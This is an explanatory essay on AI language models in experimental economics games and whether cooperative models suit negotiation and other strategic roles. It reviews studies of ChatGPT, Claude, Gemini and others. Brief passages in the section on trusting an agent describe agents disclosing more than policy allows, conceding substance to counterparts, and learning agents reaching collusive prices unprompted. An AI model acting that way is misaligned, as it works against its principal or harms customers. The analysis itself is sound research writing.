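# Can AI systems that are more cooperative than the median human be trusted in roles that require strategic judgement?

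## What does it mean to call an AI more cooperative than the median human?

Experimental economists study generosity, trust and cooperation by having people play short games for money. Researchers now give the same games to AI systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of human players. They found that where the chatbots differed from the median human, they tended to be more generous, trusting and cooperative. In a University of Michigan School of Information news release, *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), lead author Qiaozhu Mei concluded that AI with these tendencies may suit negotiation, dispute resolution, customer service and caregiving.

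In most such work, the AI acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as making offers or purchases, towards a goal someone has given it. Its counterparty is the person or agent on the other side of the negotiation or game. Supporters argue that a cooperative agent will reach more agreements and cause less ill will than one that takes as much as it can. Critics answer that counterparties will exploit the agent once they learn how readily it concedes, and that a habit suited to shared interests will lead it to concede too much where interests conflict. They also doubt that one narrow disposition, repeated across a huge number of conversations, can represent the varied people it serves.

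### The games

Much of the evidence comes from five games. In the standard version, the players are anonymous strangers who meet once, so being generous can't earn them a later favour or a good reputation. Fehr and Charness (2024) point out in *Social Preferences*, a review of three decades of this research, that the key player always has one simple choice that earns the most money. When players systematically depart from that choice, it is evidence that they care about something other than money.

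In the **dictator game**, one player receives a sum, such as $100, and decides how much of it to give to a second player. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing. Because the recipient cannot respond, researchers treat the gift as a measure of altruism, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to raise someone else's without expecting anything in return. Fehr and Charness put the typical gift at around 20% of the money. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner, 2018) puts it at around 28%.

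In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept a single dollar, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer no more. Real responders often reject lopsided offers at their own expense, and proposers, who expect this, offer roughly 40% of the money. The refusals show either an attachment to fairness or spite. The offers are harder to interpret, because a selfish proposer who fears a refusal will also offer a decent share.

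In the **trust game**, an investor sends a banker any part of $100, the experimenter triples it, and the banker chooses how much to return. A selfish banker returns nothing. A selfish investor foresees this and sends nothing, which leaves the pair with $100 instead of the $300 they could have had. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure reciprocity, the habit of answering kindness with kindness.

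In the **public goods game**, four players each start with some money, say $20, and choose how much to put into a common pot. In the version Mei and colleagues used, every player then receives half of the pot's total, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and two dollars to the group as a whole. Each player leaves with $40 if all four contribute everything, and with $20 if nobody contributes. But the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so the game measures cooperation against free-riding.

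The **prisoner's dilemma** reduces the same conflict to two players and two moves. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* has a common set of payoffs, with player A's points first in each cell:

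| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets A more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same payoffs, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player needs to know only their own payoffs for this argument to work. It also shows that an ordinary swap has the same structure. If Bill and Rose each want the other's cap, each does best by keeping their own cap and getting the other's, yet both are better off trading than not.

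Repeating the game changes the incentives, because each player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Suppose B will respond to a single defection by defecting in every later round. If A defects now, A gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in each later round (1 instead of 3). A breaks even after one more round and is worse off after two. Even a wholly selfish player may therefore cooperate, at least until the end of the game is near. B's policy is a severe form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who do not.

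### Cooperation, altruism, fairness, trust and agreeableness

The five words describe different properties, and an agent can have some of these properties without the others. Reports about AI and these games often use the words interchangeably.

A cooperative disposition is a tendency to choose actions that raise the joint payoff even when another action would give the chooser more. Altruism need not raise the joint payoff. When the dictator in a dictator game gives away half of $100, the two players still have $100 between them. Cooperative behaviour also need not come from altruism, as the selfish player in the repeated game shows. For AI agents, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) separates "simple" altruism, an inherent concern for the welfare of others, from cooperation that depends on conditions that let the parties align their goals and coordinate. The difference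 matters to a principal because an agent that cooperates in expectation of a return has a reason to stop when the return stops, while an altruistic agent may go on giving.

Fairness concerns how the payoffs compare. Fehr and Charness set out a simple model that separates it from altruism. When a player has less than the other, the player's satisfaction is

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff,

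and when the player has at least as much, the same formula applies with a different weight, β, in place of α. A selfish player has both weights at zero. An altruist puts a positive weight on the other's payoff in at least one of the two situations and a negative weight in neither. An inequality-averse player has a positive β and a negative α, and so gives when ahead but will pay to pull the other down when behind.

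Suppose a player can choose either 400 each or a split that gives them 375 and the other player 750. An altruist with an α of 0.1 values the unequal split at 412.5, so they take it. An inequality-averse player with an α of −0.1 values it at 337.5, so they refuse. The review describes an experiment by Charness and Rabin in which half of the students took the unequal split. Those who turned it down may have been selfish or may have cared a good deal about fairness, and we can't tell which from that one choice.

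Being cooperative also does not guarantee an agent cooperation from others. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants who knew they were dealing with machines exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds, then chose whether to cooperate. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as people cooperated with one another, but significantly less often with selfish agents and with agents that almost always cooperated.

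Trust is an expectation about someone else, but an investor in a trust game might also send money to the banker out of generosity. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* describes a way to remove the generosity by having the same person play a dictator game and subtracting what they gave there from what they sent in the trust game. Someone who sends $50 as an investor and gives $20 as a dictator has staked $30 on the hope of a return. An AI system that sends a lot as an investor is trusting, but this is no evidence that it is trustworthy, which the banker's role comes closer to testing.

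Agreeableness is a personality trait that psychologists measure by questionnaire, one of the "Big Five" along with extraversion, neuroticism, conscientiousness and openness. Mei and colleagues distinguish it from a tendency to cooperate, and their results support the distinction. ChatGPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32.4% of the human respondents, but it cooperated more than the median player in the games. A chatbot's answers to a personality questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to how it will act in games involving money.

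### What a median leaves out

The median is the middle choice when everyone's choices are ranked from lowest to highest. Suppose eleven people decide how much to give in a dictator game, and five give nothing, one gives $20 and five give $50. The median gift is $20, though only one person gave that amount. An AI that always gives $50 is more generous than the median human in this group, but only as generous as five of its members. If all eleven had given $20, the median would be the same, but the AI would be more generous than everyone in the group.

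Human play looks more like the first group. Mei and colleagues found that people's choices vary widely and generally cluster around several points. In the prisoner's dilemma, players have only two choices, and 45.1% of the human players cooperated in the opening round. The median human therefore defected, so an AI that cooperates is more cooperative than the median human, even though nearly half of the people did the same.

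The median also depends on who is sampled. The human players in that comparison were mostly college and high school students, whose social preferences differ from the general public's. Fehr and Charness collect studies that sort people by how they weigh their own payoff against another's. Purely selfish people make up 29% to 58% of the student samples but only 5% to 20% of samples drawn from the broad population. Altruists are also less common in the broader samples, averaging 19% compared with 37% among students. Many more people in the broader samples are averse to inequality and will hurt someone who is ahead of them. An AI that stands out among students for its giving might stand out less for that among the public, and more for never punishing an unfair partner.

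### Trusting an agent in a role

Strategic judgement means choosing well when the result depends on what others, with their own aims, will do. A disposition alone is not enough for this, as a variant of the ultimatum game shows. Fehr and Charness consider people who would refuse any offer below 40% from a single proposer. Suppose two such people compete as responders and the proposer offers 3%. If one refuses and the other accepts, the proposer still keeps 97% and the one who refused gets nothing. A responder who expects the rival to accept therefore does best to accept too, however strongly they object to the split. Their preference is the same in both games, but the best move changes because refusing no longer prevents the unfair outcome.

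To be trusted in a role that calls for this kind of judgement, an agent must be competent, loyal to its principal, and resistant to manipulation, and its effects on third parties must be acceptable.

Competence is the ability to understand a situation and find good moves in it. An agent can be competent without being cooperative, and vice versa. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports on AI agents that were instructed to cooperate and could help one another without losing anything themselves. Some failed because they could not carry out the task, while others understood it but still held back. The more capable models were sometimes less cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different providers have become more alike in competitive play but still differ in how they cooperate. A buyer who chooses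 an agent by its capability scores would not see that difference.

Loyalty means pursuing the principal's aims, including getting along with others where that helps. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a collection of test items for AI systems, describes two ways an agent can fail at this. It may refuse to coordinate when its task requires it, or it may cooperate too much by absorbing a counterpart's failures, disclosing more than policy allows, or conceding points of substance to "keep the partnership working." The games above mostly cannot detect these failures, because the player gives away its own winnings and has no principal.

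An agent could be capable and loyal but still exploitable. Exploitability is how much a counterparty can gain at an agent's expense by taking advantage of its predictable behaviour. In a negotiation, the counterparty may lie about its reservation price (the worst price it would accept), plead hardship, or try one appeal after another until something works. The recipient in a standard dictator game can do none of this, so a generous split in that game is weak evidence of how well the agent would resist these tactics.

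The payoff table also leaves out third parties. Suppose A and B are two shops, and cooperating means keeping prices high while defecting means undercutting. If both cooperate, they earn 3 points each, but their customers pay for it. This is collusion, which is cooperation between parties who are meant to compete, at someone else's expense. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites earlier work by Calvano and colleagues in which learning agents reached collusive prices without being instructed to.

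How much each of these requirements matters depends on how far the interests in a role overlap. In care they mostly align, since the carer's task is the good of the person cared for. They also mostly align in mediation, at least where both sides want a settlement and the mediator represents neither. In procurement and contract negotiation, buyer and seller both want a deal but have opposing interests in the price. Interests conflict in pricing against competitors. They also mostly conflict in advising a government in a crisis with an adversary, although the two sides usually share an interest in avoiding war. Mei's list of suitable work includes caregiving, where interests mostly align, and negotiation, where they partly do, but no role in which they mainly conflict.

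## Are today's AI systems more cooperative than people?

The belief that AI is more cooperative than the median human is based largely on games played by two versions of ChatGPT from March 2023. Researchers have since tested dozens of other models in similar games. Some cooperate far more than people do, and some hardly ever cooperate.

### The 2023 experiments with ChatGPT

In a 2024 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which they called ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4. Each chatbot played every role in every game, usually in 30 separate sessions, under the same instructions human players had received. The human choices came from 88,595 people who played the games on the classroom platform MobLab between 2015 and 2023. Because chatbots can't be paid, the researchers asked each one how it would play.

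The prisoner's dilemma ran for five rounds. ChatGPT-4 cooperated in the opening round in 91.7% of sessions and ChatGPT-3 in 76.7%, against 45.1% of people. To see what such choices would earn, the researchers matched each one with choices drawn at random from the human players and averaged the payoffs:

| Role | A person earns | ChatGPT-4 earns | A person's partner earns | ChatGPT-4's partner earns |
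|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | $74 | $50 | $26 | $50 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | $34 | $46 | $35 | $46 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | $35 | $38 | $34 | $40 |
| Trust game, investor | $111 | $108 | $76 | $84 |
| Trust game, banker (after a $50 investment) | $91 | $61 | $109 | $139 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, first round | $345 | $205 | $345 | $531 |

In the seventh role, contributor in the public goods game, ChatGPT-4 earned about 7% less than a person did, and each of its partners earned about 7% more. In all seven roles, the partner earned more with ChatGPT-4 than with a human player, and ChatGPT-4 earned less than a person did in every game except the ultimatum game.

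The ultimatum game is the exception because generous offers reduce refusals. ChatGPT-4 always offered an equal split, which the payoffs imply about 92% of human responders would accept. Human proposers and responders matched at random would agree only about 69% of the time. As a responder, ChatGPT-4 was most often willing to accept as little as $1, which also reduces refusals, although in some sessions it required at least $50.

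The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma imply that each act of cooperation cost the player $300 and gave the partner $400. With its generous opening move, ChatGPT-4 earned 40% less than a person did, and its partner earned 54% more than a person's partner did.

Mei and colleagues then looked for a goal that would predict these choices. They scored outcomes as

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

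where b is the payoff weight, the share of weight that a player's choices imply for its own payoff. A player with a b of 1 is selfish, and one with a b of 0.5 counts both payoffs equally. For each value of b, the researchers worked out the best score a player could expect against human partners, and how far short of it the actual choices fell as a proportion. They squared the shortfalls, averaged them across the games and picked the b that gave the smallest average. It was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people.

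Even that small difference can reverse a choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the score of a player with weight b by 300 × b and raises it by 400 × (1 − b), so cooperating gives a higher score than defecting whenever b is below about 0.57. A player with a weight of 0.5 cooperates, and a player with a weight of 0.6 defects.

A single weight is still a rough summary of behavior. In the dictator game, every split adds up to $100, so a player with a weight (b) of 0.5 has no reason to prefer the equal split that ChatGPT-4 chose every time. In the ultimatum game, the best-fitting weight was 1, the selfish value, since a decent offer there also protects the proposer's earnings. People varied so much that no single weight predicted their choices well.

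ChatGPT-4's cooperation was also conditional. When its partner defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4 defected in the second round in every session where it had first cooperated. In later rounds, though, it often went back to cooperating while the partner kept defecting. Other experiments found GPT-4 less forgiving. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook chapter, describes one in which it defected for good after a single defection, even when the other player later cooperated.

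Matthew Jackson, one of the study's authors, explained how such cooperative chatbots could score low on agreeableness in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better*. He gave the example of an official who politely says "sorry, I can't do that" and is therefore agreeable but not cooperative. He thought ChatGPT was more likely to do the helpful thing without being pleasant about it.

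Mei inferred the list of suitable work from the direction in which the chatbots differed from people. The researchers did not test the chatbots in any of those jobs. They also cautioned that their human players were students, that other games might suit particular tasks better, and that two chatbots tested at one time do not represent AI in general. Jackson added that it was unclear how stable the behaviour would be.

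### Twenty-five models in 2026

It has not proved stable. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, an April 2026 paper by Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University, describes a much larger test, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games over 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and one each about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar.

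Cooperation rates in those ten games ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. As a human reference, Affonso used an average of about 37% from a meta-analysis of prisoner's dilemmas that people played only once. Fourteen of the 25 models cooperated more often than that, four of them by less than three percentage points. Only ten models exceeded the 45.1% that Mei and colleagues found among students.

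The comparison is loose in any case. The people behind the 37% figure played a stranger once, whereas the models mostly played ten rounds with the same partner, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. But some of the models' partners were simple programs that always defected, and a sensible player soon stops cooperating with those. The crowded-bar game is also an imperfect measure of cooperation because it mainly tests how well players guess what others will do. Going out is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go.

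The models also faced different opponents. Sixteen of them, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination. The nine frontier models (the developers' most capable) played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination, so their margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 64% to 79%, well above the human reference. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which cooperated 35.7% of the time, it runs from about 26% to 46%, so the model could be more or less cooperative than people.

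#### Changes between versions

Successive models from the same company often behaved quite differently. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A business that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in a purchasing agent would have got a model that cooperated about an eighth as often.

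Neither trend holds across all the company's models. Among OpenAI's larger models, the cooperation rate fell from 53.7% in GPT-4.1 to 23.0% in GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% in GPT-5.4. Affonso's most striking figure for OpenAI, a 33-fold fall, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model of its generation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell back to 35.7%. Only Anthropic's results look stable, with all four of its frontier models between 69.0% and 71.5%, but those models span just two releases, 4.5 and 4.6.

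A later experiment found a similar jump in a different game. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to "take", which ends the game and gives the taker the larger share, or "pass", which lets the other player decide. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn takes at the first opportunity. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) includes a version in which the players split the money equally if neither ever takes. In that version, GPT-5.1 passed every time, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took at every turn from the third onwards. GPT-5.1 cooperated less when both players would get nothing if neither ever took, but the choice of model still affected play more than the rules or the wording of the prompt did.

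#### Reciprocity and the last round

An average cooperation rate does not reveal whom a model cooperates with. Affonso therefore calculated how often each model cooperated just after its partner had cooperated and just after its partner had defected. The last column shows cooperation in round ten, when the partner has no later round in which to retaliate:

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Final round |
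|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The most cooperative models also usually retaliated when a partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Affonso classes most of Anthropic's models as strict reciprocators, meaning they play much like tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Because this cooperation is conditional, a model can be more cooperative than people on average without being easy to exploit.

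Some less cooperative models were more lenient after a defection. DeepSeek R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time overall and 22.8% of the time after its partner defected. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2%) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%), which gives the partner a reason to defect.

Reciprocity also makes the models harder to rank, because a reciprocating model cooperates more when its partners do. In the rounds that Affonso analysed, the partners of Claude Opus 4.6 had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model. Haiku cooperated 39.8% of the time overall, 32 percentage points less than Opus. If Haiku had kept its own cooperation rates (68.5% after a partner cooperated, 5.1% after a partner defected) but faced the same mix of partner moves as Opus, it would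 have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of about 37%. Perhaps two fifths of the gap between the two models therefore reflects their partners' moves, but this estimate is rough because those moves depend partly on how the model treated the partner earlier.

In the final round, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56% to 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round nine and never in the tenth and final round. Two models with similar average cooperation rates can therefore treat a partner very differently at the end of a relationship, such as when a contract is about to expire.

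Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation in itself, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperates only as long as its reputation is useful. The models' explanations fit this. The Claude models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit to the end, while the Gemini models mentioned trust through round nine, then strategy and defection in round ten. But Affonso also accepts that the Claude models may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. And Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% in round nine to 32.2% in round ten, so the pattern does not hold for all of Anthropic's frontier models.

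#### Bargaining and trust

How much a model cooperated in these games had no apparent link to how much it demanded in the Nash demand game, a test of bargaining. In that game, two players each name a share of 100 tokens at the same time. If the demands total 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. When models played one another, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Affonso concludes that cooperativeness and hard bargaining are separate traits.

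The evidence for that conclusion does not cover the most cooperative models. Only the sixteen models in the first group played one another, and the most cooperative of them, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 56.8% of the time. Across the whole study, Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the tokens, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. So the most cooperative models may demand somewhat less after all.

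Trust and cooperation also did not always go together. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9% of the time, but it scored 0.59 on Affonso's trust index, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much a model sends in trust games. Anthropic's models averaged slightly less, at 0.57.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Two studies from 2025 found that such models often cooperate less.

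In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, in a single-round public goods game. The model could either keep its 100 points or contribute them all, and it contributed in 96% of trials. That fell to 33% when the researchers made it work through fifteen steps before deciding. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%.

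They then compared reasoning and ordinary models from four companies, with 100 trials for each model in each game:

| Model | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to public good | Share given as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
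| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 96% | 93% | 32% |

The effect was very large for OpenAI's and Google's models and small for Anthropic's. DeepSeek's non-reasoning model hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so a lack of reasoning does not guarantee cooperation. The results were different in the dictator game, where every model in the table gave at least the 20% to 28% that people typically give. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated but gave about as much as a person does, so a model can be at least as generous as people and still be much less cooperative.

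Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) used a richer public goods game. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. Players could contribute tokens to their group's pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally among the members. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

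OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens, and in 69% of its decisions it gave 5 or fewer. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, but only one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, exceeded the human average. People cooperate a great deal in a game that lets them punish free-riders, and most models that look unusually cooperative elsewhere cooperate less than they do. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished.

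Reasoning did not always reduce cooperation in either study. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 and then 12.6, although the last figure comes from a single run. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, cooperated slightly more often than DeepSeek V3, 36.6% of the time compared with 31.0%.

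The type of game may explain part of the conflict. A model that works through the payoffs of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can easily conclude that it should defect, while in a repeated game the same reasoning can show that cooperating earns more. But repetition alone did not make o1 cooperate, since it also cooperated little over ten rounds in a version whose prompt described future interaction only as uncertain. Wording could matter too. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, the steps that GPT-4o generated for itself ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", which may have steered it towards defecting.

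### How well the games measure cooperation

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared models with human players. In most of them, the models were fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the predictions of game theory. This is weaker support for the general claim than it seems, because most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Teo could seldom determine the size of a difference from the published abstracts. In the one clear comparison of cooperation, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people cooperated in 37%.

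#### Famous games

Teo also questions what such results mean, because the standard games appear in textbooks, research papers and exam answers, all of which are likely to be in a model's training data. A model may therefore reproduce a known answer without working out which choice the payoffs favour. Teo further proposes that models give the textbook solution in famous games, while people depart from it because their ability to calculate is limited.

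That proposal does not fit the review's own evidence. The textbook solutions to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game are selfish, yet the models in the review cooperated and gave more than people. If the models were repeating something from their training data, it was more likely an account of how people play or ought to play. Even so, a cooperative choice in a famous game may not carry over to a situation that nobody has written about.

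*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this worry on twelve openly available models by changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer was no longer the best one. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who refused an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants points should then refuse offers below 40 and accept offers above it. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, set its threshold correctly. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. A model can evidently play the standard game plausibly while understanding little about its incentives.

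Opening moves can also mislead, and Mei and colleagues' best-known figure, the 91.7%, is for an opening move. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to people's, but none matched people's contributions by the end. None matched the human range of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that five small open models all differed from people in how often they cooperated over 100 rounds.

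#### Wording and imaginary money

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how a model plays. ChatGPT-4 accepted as little as $1 in most ultimatum games when asked to act as a mathematician, but mostly demanded $50 when asked to act as a legislator. ChatGPT-3 gave more in dictator games when it had to explain its choice or when the prompt mentioned the game's host. These shifts may be appropriate, since people also behave differently in different roles or before an audience. Shifts caused by meaningless changes to the prompt are harder to defend. Bin Tareaf found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

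Such extreme cases were uncommon. In Bin Tareaf's study, presenting the same information differently altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the models were told or how they made their decisions altered it in 56 of 111. Affonso shuffled the order and labels of the options to guard against the problem, but did not test other cover stories or goals on a large scale. So the published rates may describe how a model plays an abstract game, and the same model might behave differently when a prompt describes a supplier or a patient.

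Another weakness is that the chatbot's payoffs are imaginary. It gives up only a number in a prompt, whereas a person who gives away real money has less to spend. The chatbot's choices show how it responds when told that certain points belong to it, and may not predict what it does with an employer's budget.

#### From choices to preferences

Even a reliable choice does not show why the model made it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that a model may cooperate because its choices give weight to the other player's payoff, because it expects something in return, or because it misjudges its opponent. A model that looks selfish may have failed to plan ahead. The payoff weight of 0.5 for ChatGPT does not distinguish between these explanations.

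Abels and colleagues measured models' preferences with fifteen standard tests, which include simple choices about dividing money, and then observed the models in three games about shared resources and common risks. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Estimates that also allowed for errors and short-sighted planning did better, and those fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. This suggests that models have some regular dispositions, but that a dictator game alone is a weak way to find them.

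#### Which people, and which model

Human cooperation also varies, so there is no single human level for an AI to exceed. The students in Mei and colleagues' data cooperated on their first move more often than the 37% average from one-shot experiments, and people who could punish free-riders contributed more than most of the models tested.

Some AI models are more cooperative than the median human, but this varies by version and game. ChatGPT-4 was more cooperative than the median student in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 was more cooperative than the median human in Affonso's games in 2026. GPT-5 Nano was not more cooperative than the median human. o1 gave away more than people typically do in the dictator game but cooperated less than they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

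## When does a cooperative disposition serve the party the AI acts for?

In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT-4's generosity left its partners richer in every game and itself poorer in all but one. An agent that played like that with its principal's money would seem a poor choice. But even a principal that doesn't care about the counterparty can gain from sending a cooperative agent if the two sides will deal with each other again, if the counterparty can see beforehand that the agent keeps its word, or if a friendlier agent rescues deals that would otherwise fall through.

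### Repeated dealings

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, asked when selfish players would cooperate without being forced to. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then ran a tournament between the fourteen entries and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It won again in a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries, including several attempts to improve on it.

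Its success depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Call the probability of a further round w. With the same payoffs as before (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), defecting against a partner who then defects forever gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is w + w² + w³ + …, which equals w/(1 − w), so cooperating pays at least as well when

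2w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, which means w ≥ 1/2.

Tit-for-tat forgives, so it is easier to take advantage of. A player can defect, cooperate through one round of punishment, and be back on good terms by the round after. That brings 5 points and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. The player gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round if there is one, so cooperating pays at least as well when

3w ≥ 2, which means w ≥ 2/3.

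Axelrod proves that above this threshold, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than cooperating with it. To keep a selfish partner cooperating, the expected number of further rounds must be at least one for the permanent punisher and two for tit-for-tat.

A cooperative agent also has to survive among counterparties who never cooperate. With w at 0.9, a relationship lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are:

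| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat scores** | 30 | 9 |
| **A constant defector scores** | 14 | 10 |

Suppose a proportion p of the population plays tit-for-tat, everyone else always defects, and players meet at random. Tit-for-tat players average 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p, and defectors average 14p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 4p. Tit-for-tat therefore does better when p is greater than 1/17, or about 6%. Axelrod's figure is slightly lower, about 5%, because he imagines a small cluster of newcomers whom the established defectors hardly ever meet. When relationships are shorter, the newcomers need to deal with one another more often. With w at 0.5, over a fifth of their dealings must be with one another.

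Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in these pairings. It ties 30–30 or loses 9–14, and leads the population only because it scores so many points in its good partnerships. This helps a principal who wants a large total, such as a manufacturer with many suppliers, but not one who has to finish ahead of a particular rival.

The calculation also supports cooperation only if the agent can withdraw it. Axelrod shows that a strategy that is never the first to defect can resist being displaced by other strategies only if it retaliates against defection. An agent that always cooperated would score 0 over ten rounds against a player that always defected. The most cooperative of the 25 models in Affonso's games usually retaliated, so they would mostly meet this condition.

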